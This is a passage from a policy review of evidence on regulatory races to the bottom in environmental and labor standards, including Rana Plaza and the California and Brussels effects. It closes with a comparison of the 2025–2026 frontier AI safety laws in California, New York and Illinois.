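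Revesz (1997) argues in *Federalism and Environmental Regulation* that a federal minimum standard wouldn't end a race to the bottom, even if one existed. He imagines one state that is lax on pollution and strict on worker safety, and another that is the reverse. Firms are content to stay in both. If Congress then requires strict pollution control everywhere, costs rise only in the first state, which relaxes its worker safety rules to keep its factories. If Congress sets a minimum for worker safety too, states can compete through consumer law, and if that is fixed as well, through taxes.

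The legal scholar Daniel Esty objected that the move would still help, because the costs and benefits of other policies are easier to compare than those of pollution. Revesz answered that greater uncertainty about pollution doesn't show that a race over pollution rules does more damage. Both arguments leave out how well one concession substitutes for another. Weak consumer law may matter little to a refinery with high pollution-control costs, and if so, a minimum pollution standard would remove most of what a state has to offer it.

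Swire agrees with Revesz that competition usually makes environmental rules laxer, but denies that this is usually desirable. In the Oates and Schwab model, officials know how many factories a looser limit will attract, how much wages will rise, how much damage the pollution will do and how residents weigh higher wages against that damage, and they do exactly what residents want. Real officials know much less, and they hear more from a few firms with large compliance costs than from millions of people who each breathe slightly dirtier air. Swire adds that localities in the model never react to each other's choices, so the model can't produce a prisoner's dilemma. This seriously weakens it as evidence that real localities don't face one.

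Revesz replied that industry might have just as much influence in Washington, and Swire hadn't compared the two levels of government. Revesz also pointed out that lobbying would weaken pollution rules even if no factory could move. Lax rules that come from lobbying alone are not a race, because a state would have them even if it had no rivals.

The two agree that pollution crossing state lines can justify federal action, but Revesz argues that the Clean Air Act handled it badly. The Act limited the concentration of pollutants in each state's air, so a state could meet the limit by having its factories build taller chimneys that sent the pollution into neighboring states. In 1970 only two chimneys in the United States were taller than 500 feet. By 1985 more than 180 were, and 23 of them were taller than 1,000 feet.

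Kirsten Engel, another legal scholar, thought the argument needed evidence about what states actually do, so she surveyed state environmental officials for *State Environmental Standard-Setting* (Engel 1997). According to Oates, some 88% of them said that concern about where industry locates affects environmental decisions in their state. Nearly a third said their state had altered a standard when another state had a laxer one, and slightly fewer said it had done so when another state had a stricter one. Engel combined the survey with studies that found environmental rules had little effect on where firms locate, and concluded that a race to the bottom does exist. If states give up clean air to attract factories that would have come anyway, they gain nothing in return.

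Revesz replied that a small effect on location might still be worth having, and that the survey didn't cover firms expanding existing plants. A state that relaxed a rule might have started with one that was too strict. Officials also reported responding to stricter states almost as often as to laxer ones, which looks more like general imitation than a race to the bottom.

### How much industry moves

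Engel's argument relied on early studies that found almost no relocation. In 1990, McConnell and Schwab found that regional differences in environmental rules had no apparent influence on where companies put car assembly plants. Later researchers had better data and did find an effect. Many of them compared places within the United States, where the Clean Air Act requires tougher controls on polluters in areas that fail the federal air quality standards ("nonattainment areas") than in areas that meet them. Henderson (1996) also followed the same places over time, which helps rule out lasting local advantages, such as a good port, as the explanation.

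The clearest estimate in Oates's review is from Becker and Henderson (2000), who found that new plants in polluting industries opened at a 26% to 45% higher rate in areas that met the standards, where the rules were laxer. This gap is larger than the share of plants that switched areas, because each switch lowers the count in strict areas and raises it in lax ones. Suppose strict and lax areas would each have had 100 new plants under equal rules. If 12 plants switch, the lax areas have 112 and the strict ones 88, a difference of 27%. If 18 switch, the difference is 44%. The estimate is therefore consistent with about 12% to 18% of the plants that would have opened in strict areas moving to lax ones, assuming that they all open somewhere.

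Other studies suggest that the effect is concentrated in dirty industries. Xing and Kolstad found that lax environmental rules abroad attracted American investment in heavily polluting industries, but they found no significant effect on cleaner ones, according to Holzinger and Sommerer's *'Race to the Bottom' or 'Race to Brussels'?*. This fits political scientist David Vogel's view that compliance costs in all but a handful of industries are too low to make rich countries choose between competitiveness and a clean environment. The findings on foreign firms in the United States conflict. List and Co found that state environmental rules affected where multinationals chose to build, while List and colleagues later found that rules influenced domestic firms but not foreign ones.

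Even a large effect on factories wouldn't prove that states compete by being lax. Conversely, Oates also points out that officials may relax rules because they believe industry will leave, whether or not it would. Engel's respondents worried about relocation when most published studies had found little evidence of it.

American air quality also wasn't consistently poor before the federal government took charge in 1970, although a strong race to the bottom should have made it so. Oates cites work by Indur Goklany showing that particulate pollution in a sample of about 100 urban and rural areas fell substantially between 1958 and 1970. Emissions of carbon monoxide and nitrogen dioxide, however, kept growing until 1970. The country had about 82 local air pollution programs by 1956. Some states have also gone well beyond federal minimums on pesticides and hazardous waste.

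List and Gerking found no general worsening of environmental quality after the Reagan administration returned more responsibility to the states in the 1980s. Millimet found that firms spent more on pollution control than expected from earlier trends. Competition may still have kept standards from rising faster, but these findings suggest that other forces were often stronger.

### What states do when their rivals change

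Studies of enforcement measure competitive pressure more directly. Woods's 2006 study of state surface mining regulation found the asymmetric response expected in a race to the bottom. States that enforced the rules more strictly than their regional competitors adjusted their enforcement in response to those competitors, while states with stricter competitors showed no significant response.

Fredriksson and Millimet had found the opposite in data from 1977 to 1994. States tightened their policies when rivals with stricter policies did, within two years if the rival was next door and within five if it was farther away, and they didn't respond to laxer rivals. But the study measured what manufacturers spent on reducing pollution, which is only an indirect measure of what inspectors do because it also depends on the kinds of factories a state has and the technology they use. Levinson confirmed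 that states respond to their neighbors, but found no convincing evidence that competition grew stronger when Reagan gave states more control.

*Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement* (Konisky, 2007) used the enforcement records described earlier, which cover the federal air, water and hazardous waste laws from 1985 to 2000. States clearly responded to enforcement in the states they competed with for investment. But they followed their rivals in both directions, increasing enforcement when rivals did, even when this should have made them less attractive to industry.

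A companion paper tested whether fear of losing industry drives these responses. If it does, small states should respond most, along with states that have slow growth, mobile industries or many polluting ones. Konisky found modest evidence that smaller states were more responsive and little support for the other predictions. In several cases, the only states that responded were the ones that should have felt the least pressure. This is arguably worse for the race theory than the missing asymmetry, because it casts doubt on whether competition for industry caused the responses. States might have been learning from each other or following the same federal priorities.

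In the 2021 study of laws that forbid state agencies to be stricter than federal law, Woods finds that the laws spread through two kinds of competition. States competed over policy mainly with their neighbors, and over business costs mainly with a wider group of economic peers. Both findings support the race theory, but they are evidence of regulatory chill rather than falling standards.

The 35-year study by Konisky and Woods covers surface mining and air pollution enforcement. The asymmetric response appeared in both, and in mining it was stronger under Republican presidents.

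| Study | What it measured | Response to laxer rivals | Response to stricter rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fredriksson and Millimet, 2002 | Firms' spending on pollution control | No | Yes |
| Woods, 2006 | Surface mining enforcement | Yes | No |
| Konisky, 2007 | Air, water and hazardous waste enforcement | Yes | Yes |
| Konisky and Woods, 2026 | Surface mining and air enforcement | Yes | Weaker or none |

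The choice of laws partly explains the change between the last two rows. The newer study includes mining, where Woods had already found the asymmetry, and leaves out water and hazardous waste. But both studies include air pollution, so the choice of laws can't explain all of the change. The newer study also covers 35 years, compared with 16 in Konisky's earlier data, which gives it a much better chance of distinguishing a response to lax rivals from a response to strict ones. Competition may also have changed after 2000. The presidency is a less likely explanation, since Republicans held it for about half of the earlier period and the extra effect appeared in mining.

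The longer record deserves more weight, and it makes a race to the bottom in American enforcement more likely than it seemed in 2007. Surface mining fits the theory surprisingly well, given that a coal seam can't relocate. But a company with deposits in several states can choose which one to mine next, which may be enough to worry officials. Their response may still be too small to have lowered enforcement much.

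### Why written standards rose in Europe

In Europe, by contrast, governments mostly tightened their environmental standards. Holzinger and Sommerer followed 17 standards in 24 countries, most of them European, from 1970 to 2005, and found that 865 of the 918 changes were upward.

| Kind of standard | Upward changes | Downward changes | Share upward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products, such as lead in petrol | 550 | 19 | 97% |
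| Production processes, such as sulfur dioxide from large combustion plants | 229 | 24 | 91% |
| Little bearing on trade, such as recycling targets | 86 | 10 | 90% |

Theory predicts a race to the bottom mainly in process standards. A country can refuse to import a car that pollutes its air, but it usually can't refuse steel because the steelworks polluted another country's air. Process standards nevertheless rose about as consistently as standards with little bearing on trade. However, the count behind this finding treats a country's first standard as an upward change, however weak, and gives small changes the same weight as large ones.

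Even some of the downward changes weren't real. Sixteen of them came from a new way of measuring nitrogen oxides from cars. Others came from Eastern European countries that had adopted extremely strict limits for the sake of their reputation and never implemented them. Their switch to more realistic limits in the 1990s appears in the data as a decline, although a moderate limit that factories obey protects a river better than a strict one they ignore.

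Competition doesn't seem to have driven the general rise. Countries with more trade or foreign investment did not make significantly more upward changes. But Holzinger and Sommerer's regression implies that European Union (EU) members made about 39% more upward changes than comparable nonmembers, though the effect was not statistically significant for process standards alone. Countries with a national Greenpeace office, which the researchers used as a sign of an active environmental movement, also made more upward changes.

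Holzinger and Sommerer think governments and firms avoided competition by running a "race to Brussels", where they could agree on common rules. A common rule works like a cartel, because no country can attract business by undercutting the others. It is also more stable than an ordinary price cartel, because a court can stop members from cheating when they would gain by it. Countries with strict rules have a particular interest in common ones, because their firms already meet the standard and some sell the equipment that other countries' firms will need.

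The timing fits this account reasonably well. In 1983, nine of the countries in the study had their own limits on sulfur dioxide from large combustion plants. By 1987, 14 did, and the EU set a common limit in 1988. But sulfur dioxide crosses borders, which gave governments a reason to agree on a common rule even if they weren't worried about losing industry. Holzinger and Sommerer say their data can't separate these motives. The lack of a race to the bottom in Europe may therefore mean that competitive pressure was weak, or that governments acted before it could do much damage.

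### How laws can tighten while enforcement weakens

The American and European findings are compatible because the American studies mostly measure enforcement, while the European studies measure written law. A government can win votes by passing a strict new limit and still please industry by enforcing it loosely. Voters can read about the new limit in the newspaper, but few of them will notice if the state makes fewer inspections the following year, while factory managers will.

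Suppose a state cuts its pollution limit from 100 tons per factory to 50, and the share of factories that obey falls from 90% to 60%. Factories that obey emit exactly the limit, and the rest emit 200 tons. Average emissions are 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 200 = 110 tons before the change and 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 200 = 110 tons after it, so the drop in compliance cancels out the effect of the stricter limit.

A common minimum can widen this gap. It stops states from competing through the text of the law, so the pressure moves to whatever they still control, much as Revesz predicted for worker safety. In the United States that includes inspections and penalties, and EU members also mostly enforce common European rules themselves. Nobody has shown that enforcement fell in Europe while standards rose, but a count of written limits could not have detected such a drop.

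### What this means for the six assumptions

The evidence is most useful on whether governments respond to rivals' lax regulation by loosening their own. American states probably do in surface mining and air pollution, although studies of other programs and measures found responses in both directions. This makes the assumption plausible for governments. But pollution rules became stricter over time in most of the places researchers studied, so the evidence doesn't justify the common belief that competition must lower standards.

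The assumption that there is no effective minimum standard is only partly true here. Congress sets minimum standards and is not part of the competition between states, but the states competing for factories do much of the inspecting. A national AI law or a treaty would have the same weakness if it left enforcement to governments that feared losing AI companies to each other.

Environmental rules mainly raise firms' costs rather than slow them down, so they are an imperfect test of whether caution slows a competitor. Still, the location studies show that a cost can be modest for most industries but matter a great deal to a few, and those few do the most damage. The tall chimneys are relevant to the assumption that harm falls largely on others. State officials usually answer to voters who breathe the local air, which restrains them, but the law weakened that restraint by letting them send the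 pollution to people who couldn't vote them out.

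## Whether trade competition lowers labor standards

Pollution control is a modest cost for most factories, but wages are a large part of the cost of making clothes or toys, so one might expect countries to compete harder over labor standards than over environmental rules. They could compete for foreign direct investment (FDI), in which foreign companies build or buy factories on their territory, or for export orders for the factories they already have. Evidence about one kind of competition doesn't automatically apply to the other, because a buyer can switch suppliers more easily than a company can leave a factory it owns.

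Much of the research measures whether workers can form unions, bargain collectively and strike. These rights tend to raise wages, so employers have a reason to oppose them. But a country can respect these rights and still have dangerous factories.

### Competing for foreign investment

More trade doesn't have to weaken workers' rights, even in theory. In *Foreign Direct Investment, Global Value Chains, and Labor Rights*, Im and McLaren (2021) model governments that decide how much bargaining power to give workers at foreign-owned factories. More bargaining power lets workers claim a larger share of each company's surplus but also drives some companies to rival countries.

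Suppose a country hosts 100 companies, each with a surplus of $1 million. If workers can claim 20% of the surplus, they get $20 million. If the government raises their share to 25% and 20 companies leave, workers still get $20 million (80 × 0.25), so the government has no reason to prefer either policy. If cheaper shipping doubles each company's surplus and the higher share would still drive away 20 companies, workers get $40 million under both policies, and the government still has no reason to prefer either. But if surpluses stay at $1 million and many similar countries start competing for these companies, the higher share might drive away 90 of them and leave workers with only $2.5 million.

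In the model, cheaper trade has no effect on bargaining rights, but adding countries eventually reduces them to zero. Bargaining rights depend on the number of close substitutes, not the amount of money at stake. This differs from most AI race models, in which a bigger prize makes competitors more reckless.

Davies and Vadlamannati (2011), in *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?*, looked for actual competition by applying the rival-response regression to 148 developing countries from 1985 to 2002. They used an index of 37 kinds of labor rights violations, on which higher scores mean better protection and the average is 25.7. They gave more weight to rivals with larger economies, on the theory that these rivals attract more investment.

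When labor rights scores in other countries fell by 1 point, a country's own score fell by about 0.41 points. A fall of one standard deviation (2.4 points) in other countries therefore went with a fall of about 1 point at home, or 3.8% of the average score. If every country had its own reason to cut rights by 1 point, their reactions to one another would bring each country's total cut to 1/(1 − 0.41), or about 1.7 points.

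Countries responded more clearly in how they applied their labor laws than in the laws themselves. Davies and Vadlamannati suggest that governments pass worker-friendly laws to look good and then ignore violations. Countries that had ratified two major international conventions on union rights had better laws and worse practices than they otherwise would have. Competition was strongest among countries whose standards were already weak. In those countries, a fall of one standard deviation in other countries' standards went with a 5.1% fall at home. The published version, Davies and Vadlamannati (2013), covers 135 countries, including developed ones, and reaches similar conclusions.

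This study's main weakness is its measure of rivals. Each country's rivals are all the other countries in the sample, weighted by the size of their economies, so in a given year the rivals' average is almost the same for nearly every country. The estimate therefore depends heavily on rights falling in many places at once, which could happen without any competition. When Davies and Vadlamannati add a separate constant for each year to remove worldwide changes, the coefficient goes from 0.41 to −5.8.

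They reply that the negative figure, −5.8, is an artifact. Each country's rivals' average leaves out the country itself, so a country with strong rights has a slightly lower average than its neighbors. This is a good reason to ignore the figure, but it also means that little useful variation is left once worldwide changes are removed. To defend the original result, they allow for a steady downward trend in rights. They also find that countries with weak and strong standards respond differently, although rights declined at similar rates in both groups. A shared trend alone would not explain that difference, but other worldwide shocks might have hit countries with weak standards harder.

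### Job protection in rich countries

In *A race to the bottom?*, Olney (2013) tested both parts of the argument, that companies prefer countries with lax rules and that countries undercut each other to attract them. The study covered rules that make it costly to dismiss workers, such as long notice periods or severance pay, in 26 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Olney measured investment by the sales of American companies' affiliates in those countries.

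Countries with weaker job protection attracted more investment. *The effect of import tariffs on the race to the bottom* (Buvelot, 2017), a master's thesis that builds on Olney's model, found that the effect was strongest for companies that had moved one stage of production abroad to save money and weak for those that invested to sell to local customers. This makes sense because a company that produces in a country only to save money can leave when another country becomes cheaper, while a company that wants to sell cars in Spain has a reason to stay near Spanish buyers.

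Kamata (2020), in *Labor Market Flexibility and Inward Foreign Direct Investment*, adapted Olney's method to 51 countries and found that when a country's score on the OECD's index of job protection was 1% lower, its stock of foreign investment was about 1.2% higher the following year. The relationship held mainly among countries that had joined the OECD by 1985, so it may not apply to poorer countries.

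Olney also found that countries' job protection tended to rise and fall with their competitors', and Buvelot found that this link became stronger as import tariffs fell. Both interpret this as a race to the bottom. But the findings clearly show only what Swire calls a race to laxity, because a country with very strict dismissal rules might be better off relaxing them. Countries may also have copied reforms that seemed to work elsewhere.

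Im and McLaren object more broadly that a strong response to rivals doesn't show that globalization lowers standards. Researchers would also have to show that globalization gives countries a new reason to cut them. In preliminary work, Im and McLaren found no significant effect on bargaining rights from cheaper trade or from more competing countries. They found tentative signs that globalization raises standards in countries whose competitors for investment are nearby and lowers them where those competitors are far away, but both effects were small.

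### Investment and trade may work in different directions

Mosley and Uno (2007), in *Racing to the bottom or climbing to the top?*, studied 90 developing countries from 1986 to 2002 and found that those with more incoming foreign investment had better labor rights, while those facing more trade competition had worse ones. If both relationships are causal, a country could improve workers' rights by attracting multinationals and weaken them by competing for export orders.

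Multinationals and independent suppliers plausibly have different incentives to protect labor rights. A multinational that runs its own factory may want skilled workers and a good reputation with customers, and strong labor rights can help with both. An independent supplier that sells to whichever buyer places an order has less to gain from a good reputation and more to lose from charging higher prices.

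But the finding on investment may reflect reverse causation, since multinationals may choose countries that already treat workers well. Im and McLaren point out that Mosley and Uno didn't correct for this or for lasting differences between countries. The bias could also go in the opposite direction. For example, a new pro-business government might restrict unions and cut corporate taxes, and the tax cut might attract investment. Rights would then fall as investment rose, even though investment had no effect on rights.

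The finding on trade has a different problem, because early studies often measured competitive pressure without identifying which countries sell the same goods. They used total trade as a share of the economy, or treated countries with similar incomes as competitors. A country that exports copper depends heavily on trade, but it has little reason to respond to labor standards in a country that exports clothing.

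### Five choices that change the answer

Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi argue that earlier researchers found a race to the bottom partly because of how they designed their tests. They identify five design choices that matter and base their own test of export competition on them.

The first choice, directionality, is whether to separate responses to competitors' worsening practices from responses to their improvements. Earlier studies of labor rights didn't separate them, but Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi use only the cases in which competitors' practices, taken together, got worse.

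Two more choices, specificity and proportionality, determine which competitors count. For specificity, Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi compare countries' exports using narrower product categories than earlier studies did. They don't use the narrowest available because many poor countries have gaps in their detailed trade data. For proportionality, they give more weight to competitors that export more. A small clothing exporter such as Cambodia has much more reason to watch China than China has to watch Cambodia.

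To see how much these choices matter, suppose a small country that exports clothing has three possible rivals. Export similarity is scored from 0 to 1, and the last column is that score multiplied by the rival's share of world exports in the products both countries sell.

| Rival | Size of economy | Export similarity | Share of world exports in shared products | Weight by size of economy | Weight by export competition |
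|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large clothing exporter | $2 trillion | 0.8 | 30% | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Small clothing exporter | $0.1 trillion | 0.8 | 1% | 0.02 | 0.008 |
| Large steel exporter | $4 trillion | 0 | 5% | 0.66 | 0 |

If the large clothing exporter's labor rights fall by 10 points and the steel exporter's rise by 10, the measure based on size of economy rises by 3.3 points, while the measure based on export competition falls by 2.4. A researcher using the first measure would conclude that pressure on the small exporter had eased, even though its main competitor had just become cheaper. Size is a more reasonable guide to competition for investment, which Davies and Vadlamannati were studying.

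The fourth choice is whether the weights should reflect how exposed each country is to competition. Researchers usually make each country's weights add up to one, which treats every country as equally exposed. Suppose two countries each have a single competitor, and that competitor's rights fall by 10 points. The first country's exports have a similarity of 0.9 to its competitor's, and the second country's have a similarity of 0.1. If the weights must add up to one, both countries appear to face 10 points of pressure. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi instead divide all the weights by the same number. Dividing by 0.9 gives 10 points of pressure for the first country and about 1.1 for the second.

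The last choice is how to handle endogeneity, which here means that competitors influence each other and something else may influence them all. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi use the usual remedy, predicting competitors' labor practices from how democratic those competitors are and how left-wing their governments are. This method could fail if political changes spread across borders and affect workers' rights directly, but the study's adjustment for each country's own democracy and government ideology reduces that risk.

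Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi ran the test on two datasets that measure how well countries protect union rights in practice. One covers 137 countries from 1985 to 2002 and comes from the same research project as the index that Davies and Vadlamannati used. The other covers 144 countries from 1994 to 2010. A race to the bottom would produce a positive coefficient. They got 0.004 with a standard error of 0.025 in the first dataset, and −0.025 with a standard error of 0.060 in the second. Neither is distinguishable from zero. These coefficients aren't directly comparable with the 0.41 for investment, because the weights here don't add up to one.

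The result held in most of the variations they tried. They found no race among low- and middle-income countries or among non-democracies, and none when they gave countries more or less time to respond. They also found no evidence of regulatory chill. The only exception was a version with very broad product categories, which produced a weak positive link in the second dataset. This supports their view that crude measures of competition can create the appearance of a race.

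This is the best evidence on export competition, and it makes a race to the bottom in union rights among exporters unlikely. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi didn't test competition for investment, so their result doesn't overturn the findings on investment, although several of their criticisms apply to the studies behind those findings. They also didn't measure wages, working hours or safety, so their test wouldn't detect a government that left union law alone but stopped inspecting factory buildings. They don't know why they found no race. Perhaps some countries respond to cheaper competitors by moving into better products, which may require better-treated workers.

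### Rana Plaza and the Bangladesh Accord

National data also can't show what happens when factories within one country compete for the same orders. Rana Plaza, a building near Dhaka that housed several garment factories, collapsed on April 24, 2013. The collapse killed more than 1,000 people and injured over 2,500 (Nagashima 2024, *Does international scrutiny improve workplace safety in the manufacturing sector?*).

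Many Western clothing brands already had codes of conduct, rules that a brand writes for its suppliers and usually checks through audits. Auditors had inspected two of the factories in Rana Plaza under a European industry code, but the code didn't cover the building's structure. Under such codes, a brand can also keep buying from a factory that fails an audit, and auditors may have their own reasons to be lenient.

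Suppose a factory earns 20 cents on each shirt and making its building safe would cost 15 cents a shirt. If it pays for the repairs itself, it loses three quarters of its profit. If it raises its price instead, the brand buying the shirts may give the order to a factory that hasn't made repairs. A code requiring safe buildings changes little as long as the brand's purchasing managers choose the cheapest supplier.

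In May 2013, a group of brands and two international union federations signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. Joining was voluntary, but the terms legally bound the brands that joined. Independent engineers inspected the factories and published their findings. Brands had to make sure their suppliers could afford the repairs and had to stop buying from any that refused to make them. The unions could take a brand to arbitration if it broke the agreement. A factory that made repairs therefore no longer had to compete with unsafe ones for these brands' orders.

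Brands could still have avoided the cost by moving their orders to another country. The Accord therefore committed them to keep orders from their main suppliers at about the same level for two years, as long as this was commercially viable. Some large North American retailers, including Walmart and Gap, stayed out and set up their own inspection program, which unions were not party to.

Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2020), in *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers*, estimated that garment workers' conditions improved after the collapse and that women's wages rose at first. But by 2016, according to Evidensia's summary of the study, women's wages had fallen by 20%, and the share of women with a written contract may have fallen by 19 percentage points. The proposed explanation is that employers recovered the cost of better conditions, such as sick leave, by paying less to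 women who earned more than the legal minimum.

This resembles Revesz's argument that a minimum standard for pollution would push states to compete through worker safety instead. The new rules made it harder for factories to save money on working conditions, so they saved on wages where the minimum wage allowed it. Workers may still have been better off, since a lower risk of dying at work can be worth a considerable loss of pay, but they gained less than the safety improvements alone would suggest.

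The wage and contract figures come from the 2020 version, so they are less certain than the improvement in working conditions. The published version, Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2023), reports an improvement that Nagashima describes as dramatic. It also notes that, at around the same time, the government raised the minimum wage, audits became more prominent, and retailers grew more reluctant to let suppliers subcontract to smaller factories. That last change probably moved some orders to larger factories, which may have been safer to begin with.

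The researchers explain in a VoxEU column that their estimates capture the net effect of the reforms and retailers' other responses. The estimates therefore can't show how much the Accord achieved by itself or whether it worked better than voluntary audits. The case for the Accord over a code of conduct rests mostly on its design, which gave brands a legal reason to act on what inspectors found.

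### When standards fell and when they rose

Labor standards seem most likely to fall when governments are trying to attract companies that can easily go elsewhere, especially if protection is already weak and officials can reduce it further without changing the law. Standards rose in Bangladesh after a disaster drew attention to its factories and many large foreign buyers demanded the same improvements at once. Because they acted together, these buyers were able to improve safety, when they might otherwise have pushed both prices and safety down.

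This makes it more plausible that rivals respond to lax standards by loosening their own when they compete for investment than when they compete for sales. Both kinds of competition could matter for AI. Governments compete for investment when they want AI companies to build data centers or laboratories on their territory, while AI companies compete for customers, somewhat as exporters do. The comparison is loose, however, because Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi studied how governments respond to export competition, and a company can change its safety practices much faster than a government can change workers' rights.

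Rana Plaza is more relevant to the assumptions about buyers, harm and minimum standards. The danger fell on garment workers rather than on the people who bought the clothes, and brands agreed to binding safety rules only after more than 1,000 people had died. But the brands and unions set this minimum standard themselves, without waiting for a government. Large customers of AI companies could in principle do the same by refusing to buy systems that fail a shared safety test. They would need a way to inspect those systems, though, and an AI company with enough other customers could reject their demand.

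## How large markets raise standards elsewhere, from car emissions to AI law

The brands that signed the Bangladesh Accord could insist on safer buildings because factories needed their orders. A government with a large market has similar power over companies that want to sell there. If California requires cleaner cars, a carmaker must build them or give up its California customers, and building every car that way may be cheaper than making two versions. Political scientists call this the California effect, a term associated with David Vogel. The legal scholar Anu Bradford described the same pattern in European Union rules in *The Brussels Effect* (2012), which gave the pattern its other name.

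The effect takes two forms. In the de facto form, companies follow the strict rules everywhere, even though no other government has changed its laws. In the de jure form, other governments adopt the rules too. Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, explains that exporters often lobby for such laws because they have already paid to comply and want their competitors at home to face the same costs.

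Neither form has to be a race to the top, because the strict government isn't responding to its rivals, and in the de facto form its rivals don't respond either. Companies' standards can still rise while most governments stay lax. The rival-response test would not detect that rise because it covers only what governments do.

### Five conditions and a cost example

Bradford argues that a government can set rules for companies worldwide only if five conditions hold:

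1. The market is large. Companies lose more by leaving it than by complying.
2. Regulators are capable. They have the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish companies that break them or shut them out of the market.
3. The rules are stricter than those elsewhere. Otherwise companies have nothing new to comply with.
4. The target can't move. Consumers stay where they are, while investors can send their money to another country.
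5. One standard is cheaper than several. A company may be unable to keep separate versions for legal or technical reasons, or the second version may simply cost too much.

The fourth condition explains why a government can export one rule but come under pressure to relax another. A food company has to follow European food rules to keep its European customers, but traders could avoid a European tax on financial transactions by trading elsewhere. The American states that competed through lax pollution enforcement were trying to keep factories, whose owners can move them or at least threaten to.

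An invented example shows how the first and last conditions work together. A carmaker sells 1 million cars a year and makes $1,000 profit on each. One state then requires a cleaner engine that adds $100 to the cost of each car, and the carmaker can't raise its prices. It can stop selling cars in that state, build a separate clean version for that state, or build only clean cars.

| State's share of sales | Yearly cost of a separate version | Profit if it leaves | Profit with two versions | Profit with only clean cars | Best choice |
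|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $50 million | $800 million | $930 million | $900 million | Two versions |
| 20% | $100 million | $800 million | $880 million | $900 million | Only clean cars |
| 5% | $100 million | $950 million | $895 million | $900 million | Leave |

When the state has 20% of sales, building only clean cars means spending an extra $100 on each of the 800,000 cars sold elsewhere, or $80 million. The carmaker does this only if making a separate version would cost more. A state with 5% of sales gets no clean cars from this company, and its rule doesn't make the cars sold elsewhere any cleaner.

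### Where the effect worked and where it failed

Car emission standards are the classic case. Saikawa's *Policy Diffusion of Automobile Emission Standards* finds a race to the top that includes developing countries, which earlier studies had left out. Because the standards were compulsory, this is better evidence than a few examples of companies voluntarily doing more. It doesn't prove that trade caused the whole rise, though. Governments also tighten car standards to reduce air pollution in their own cities, and in Holzinger and Sommerer's European data, even standards with little bearing on trade mostly rose.

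Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash (2009) found signs of a California effect in labor rights, even though rules about how a product is made should spread less easily than rules about the product itself. An inspector at the border can't tell from a shirt whether the person who sewed it was free to join a union. Across 90 developing countries from 1986 to 2002, countries had stronger labor laws when the countries buying their exports did. The link was weaker for labor practices than for laws, as one would expect if importers can read a foreign law but can't easily check what happens inside a foreign factory.

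Certificates partly solve that problem. Saikawa cites Prakash and Potoski's finding that ISO 14001, a voluntary standard for how an organization manages its effects on the environment, spread to countries whose major export markets had already adopted it. A buyer who can't observe a supplier's waste management can still ask for the certificate, although its reliability depends on the audit behind it.

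The effect fails when a company doesn't need the strict market. The EU's End-of-life Vehicles Directive restricts toxic heavy metals in cars and requires recyclable parts. According to Bradford, it changed what Japanese and Korean carmakers did but had little influence on American ones, which sold almost no cars in Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) write in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that European chemical rules spread widely because chemical companies sell worldwide. Metal rules didn't, because the metal industry is mostly regional and few companies could carry them abroad.

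The effect of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened US corporate governance rules, is less clear. Some researchers think it raised standards worldwide, while others think it drove foreign companies to list their shares elsewhere. Both are plausible, since a company can change stock exchanges much more easily than a carmaker can replace its customers.

### Three state laws on frontier AI

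California was also the first American state to pass a law aimed at the safety of the most advanced AI models. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, according to AGORA's database copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The leading companies had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily, and the law made them mandatory.

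Most of SB 53 is about how a company develops and manages its models. For example, developers must send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. The main rule tied to a product requires a developer to publish a report, including a summary of its risk assessments, when it releases a new model. The law doesn't forbid releasing a dangerous model.

According to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required an independent audit every year. In March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments that removed both rules and copied much of California's text.

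Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Illinois lawmakers generally took the stronger version wherever California and New York differed, and added a yearly independent audit (DLA Piper, *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026).

| | California | New York, as amended | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but 2028 for frameworks and audits |
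| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | No | No | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Special protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

These laws meet some of Bradford's conditions much better than others. The market is large enough. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that the three states have about 40% of the American AI market, although they have only about 20% of the population. A developer also can't avoid these laws just by moving its offices. New York's law covers any frontier model deployed or operating there, and Illinois will require large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop,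 deploy or operate one in the state.

Building separate versions of an AI model for different states would usually make little sense. A developer spends heavily on training a model and then sells it in many places, so precautions taken during training protect users in Texas as well as California. Siegmann and Anderljung call the alternative "early forking", in which a company splits its product near the start of development and must then maintain two sets of technology. A risk report is even harder to confine to one state, because anyone can read it once it is on the company's website.

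This partly reverses the usual pattern, in which product standards spread to other markets more easily than rules about how products are developed. A rule about AI development is harder for outsiders to check, but it is also harder for a company to apply in only one market. A product rule can be easier to confine. For example, if a state required chatbots to refuse certain questions, a company might change the answers only for users in that state and leave the underlying model unchanged.

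The states fall short mainly on strictness and enforcement power. Their laws mostly require companies to disclose what they do, so disclosure spreads to the rest of the country, along with any precautions companies choose to put in their own frameworks. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, and a much smaller share for the biggest. Even the Illinois audit only checks compliance with the law's framework rules. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a group that helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that a company could do everything in its framework and still release something risky.

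### Copying or competing?

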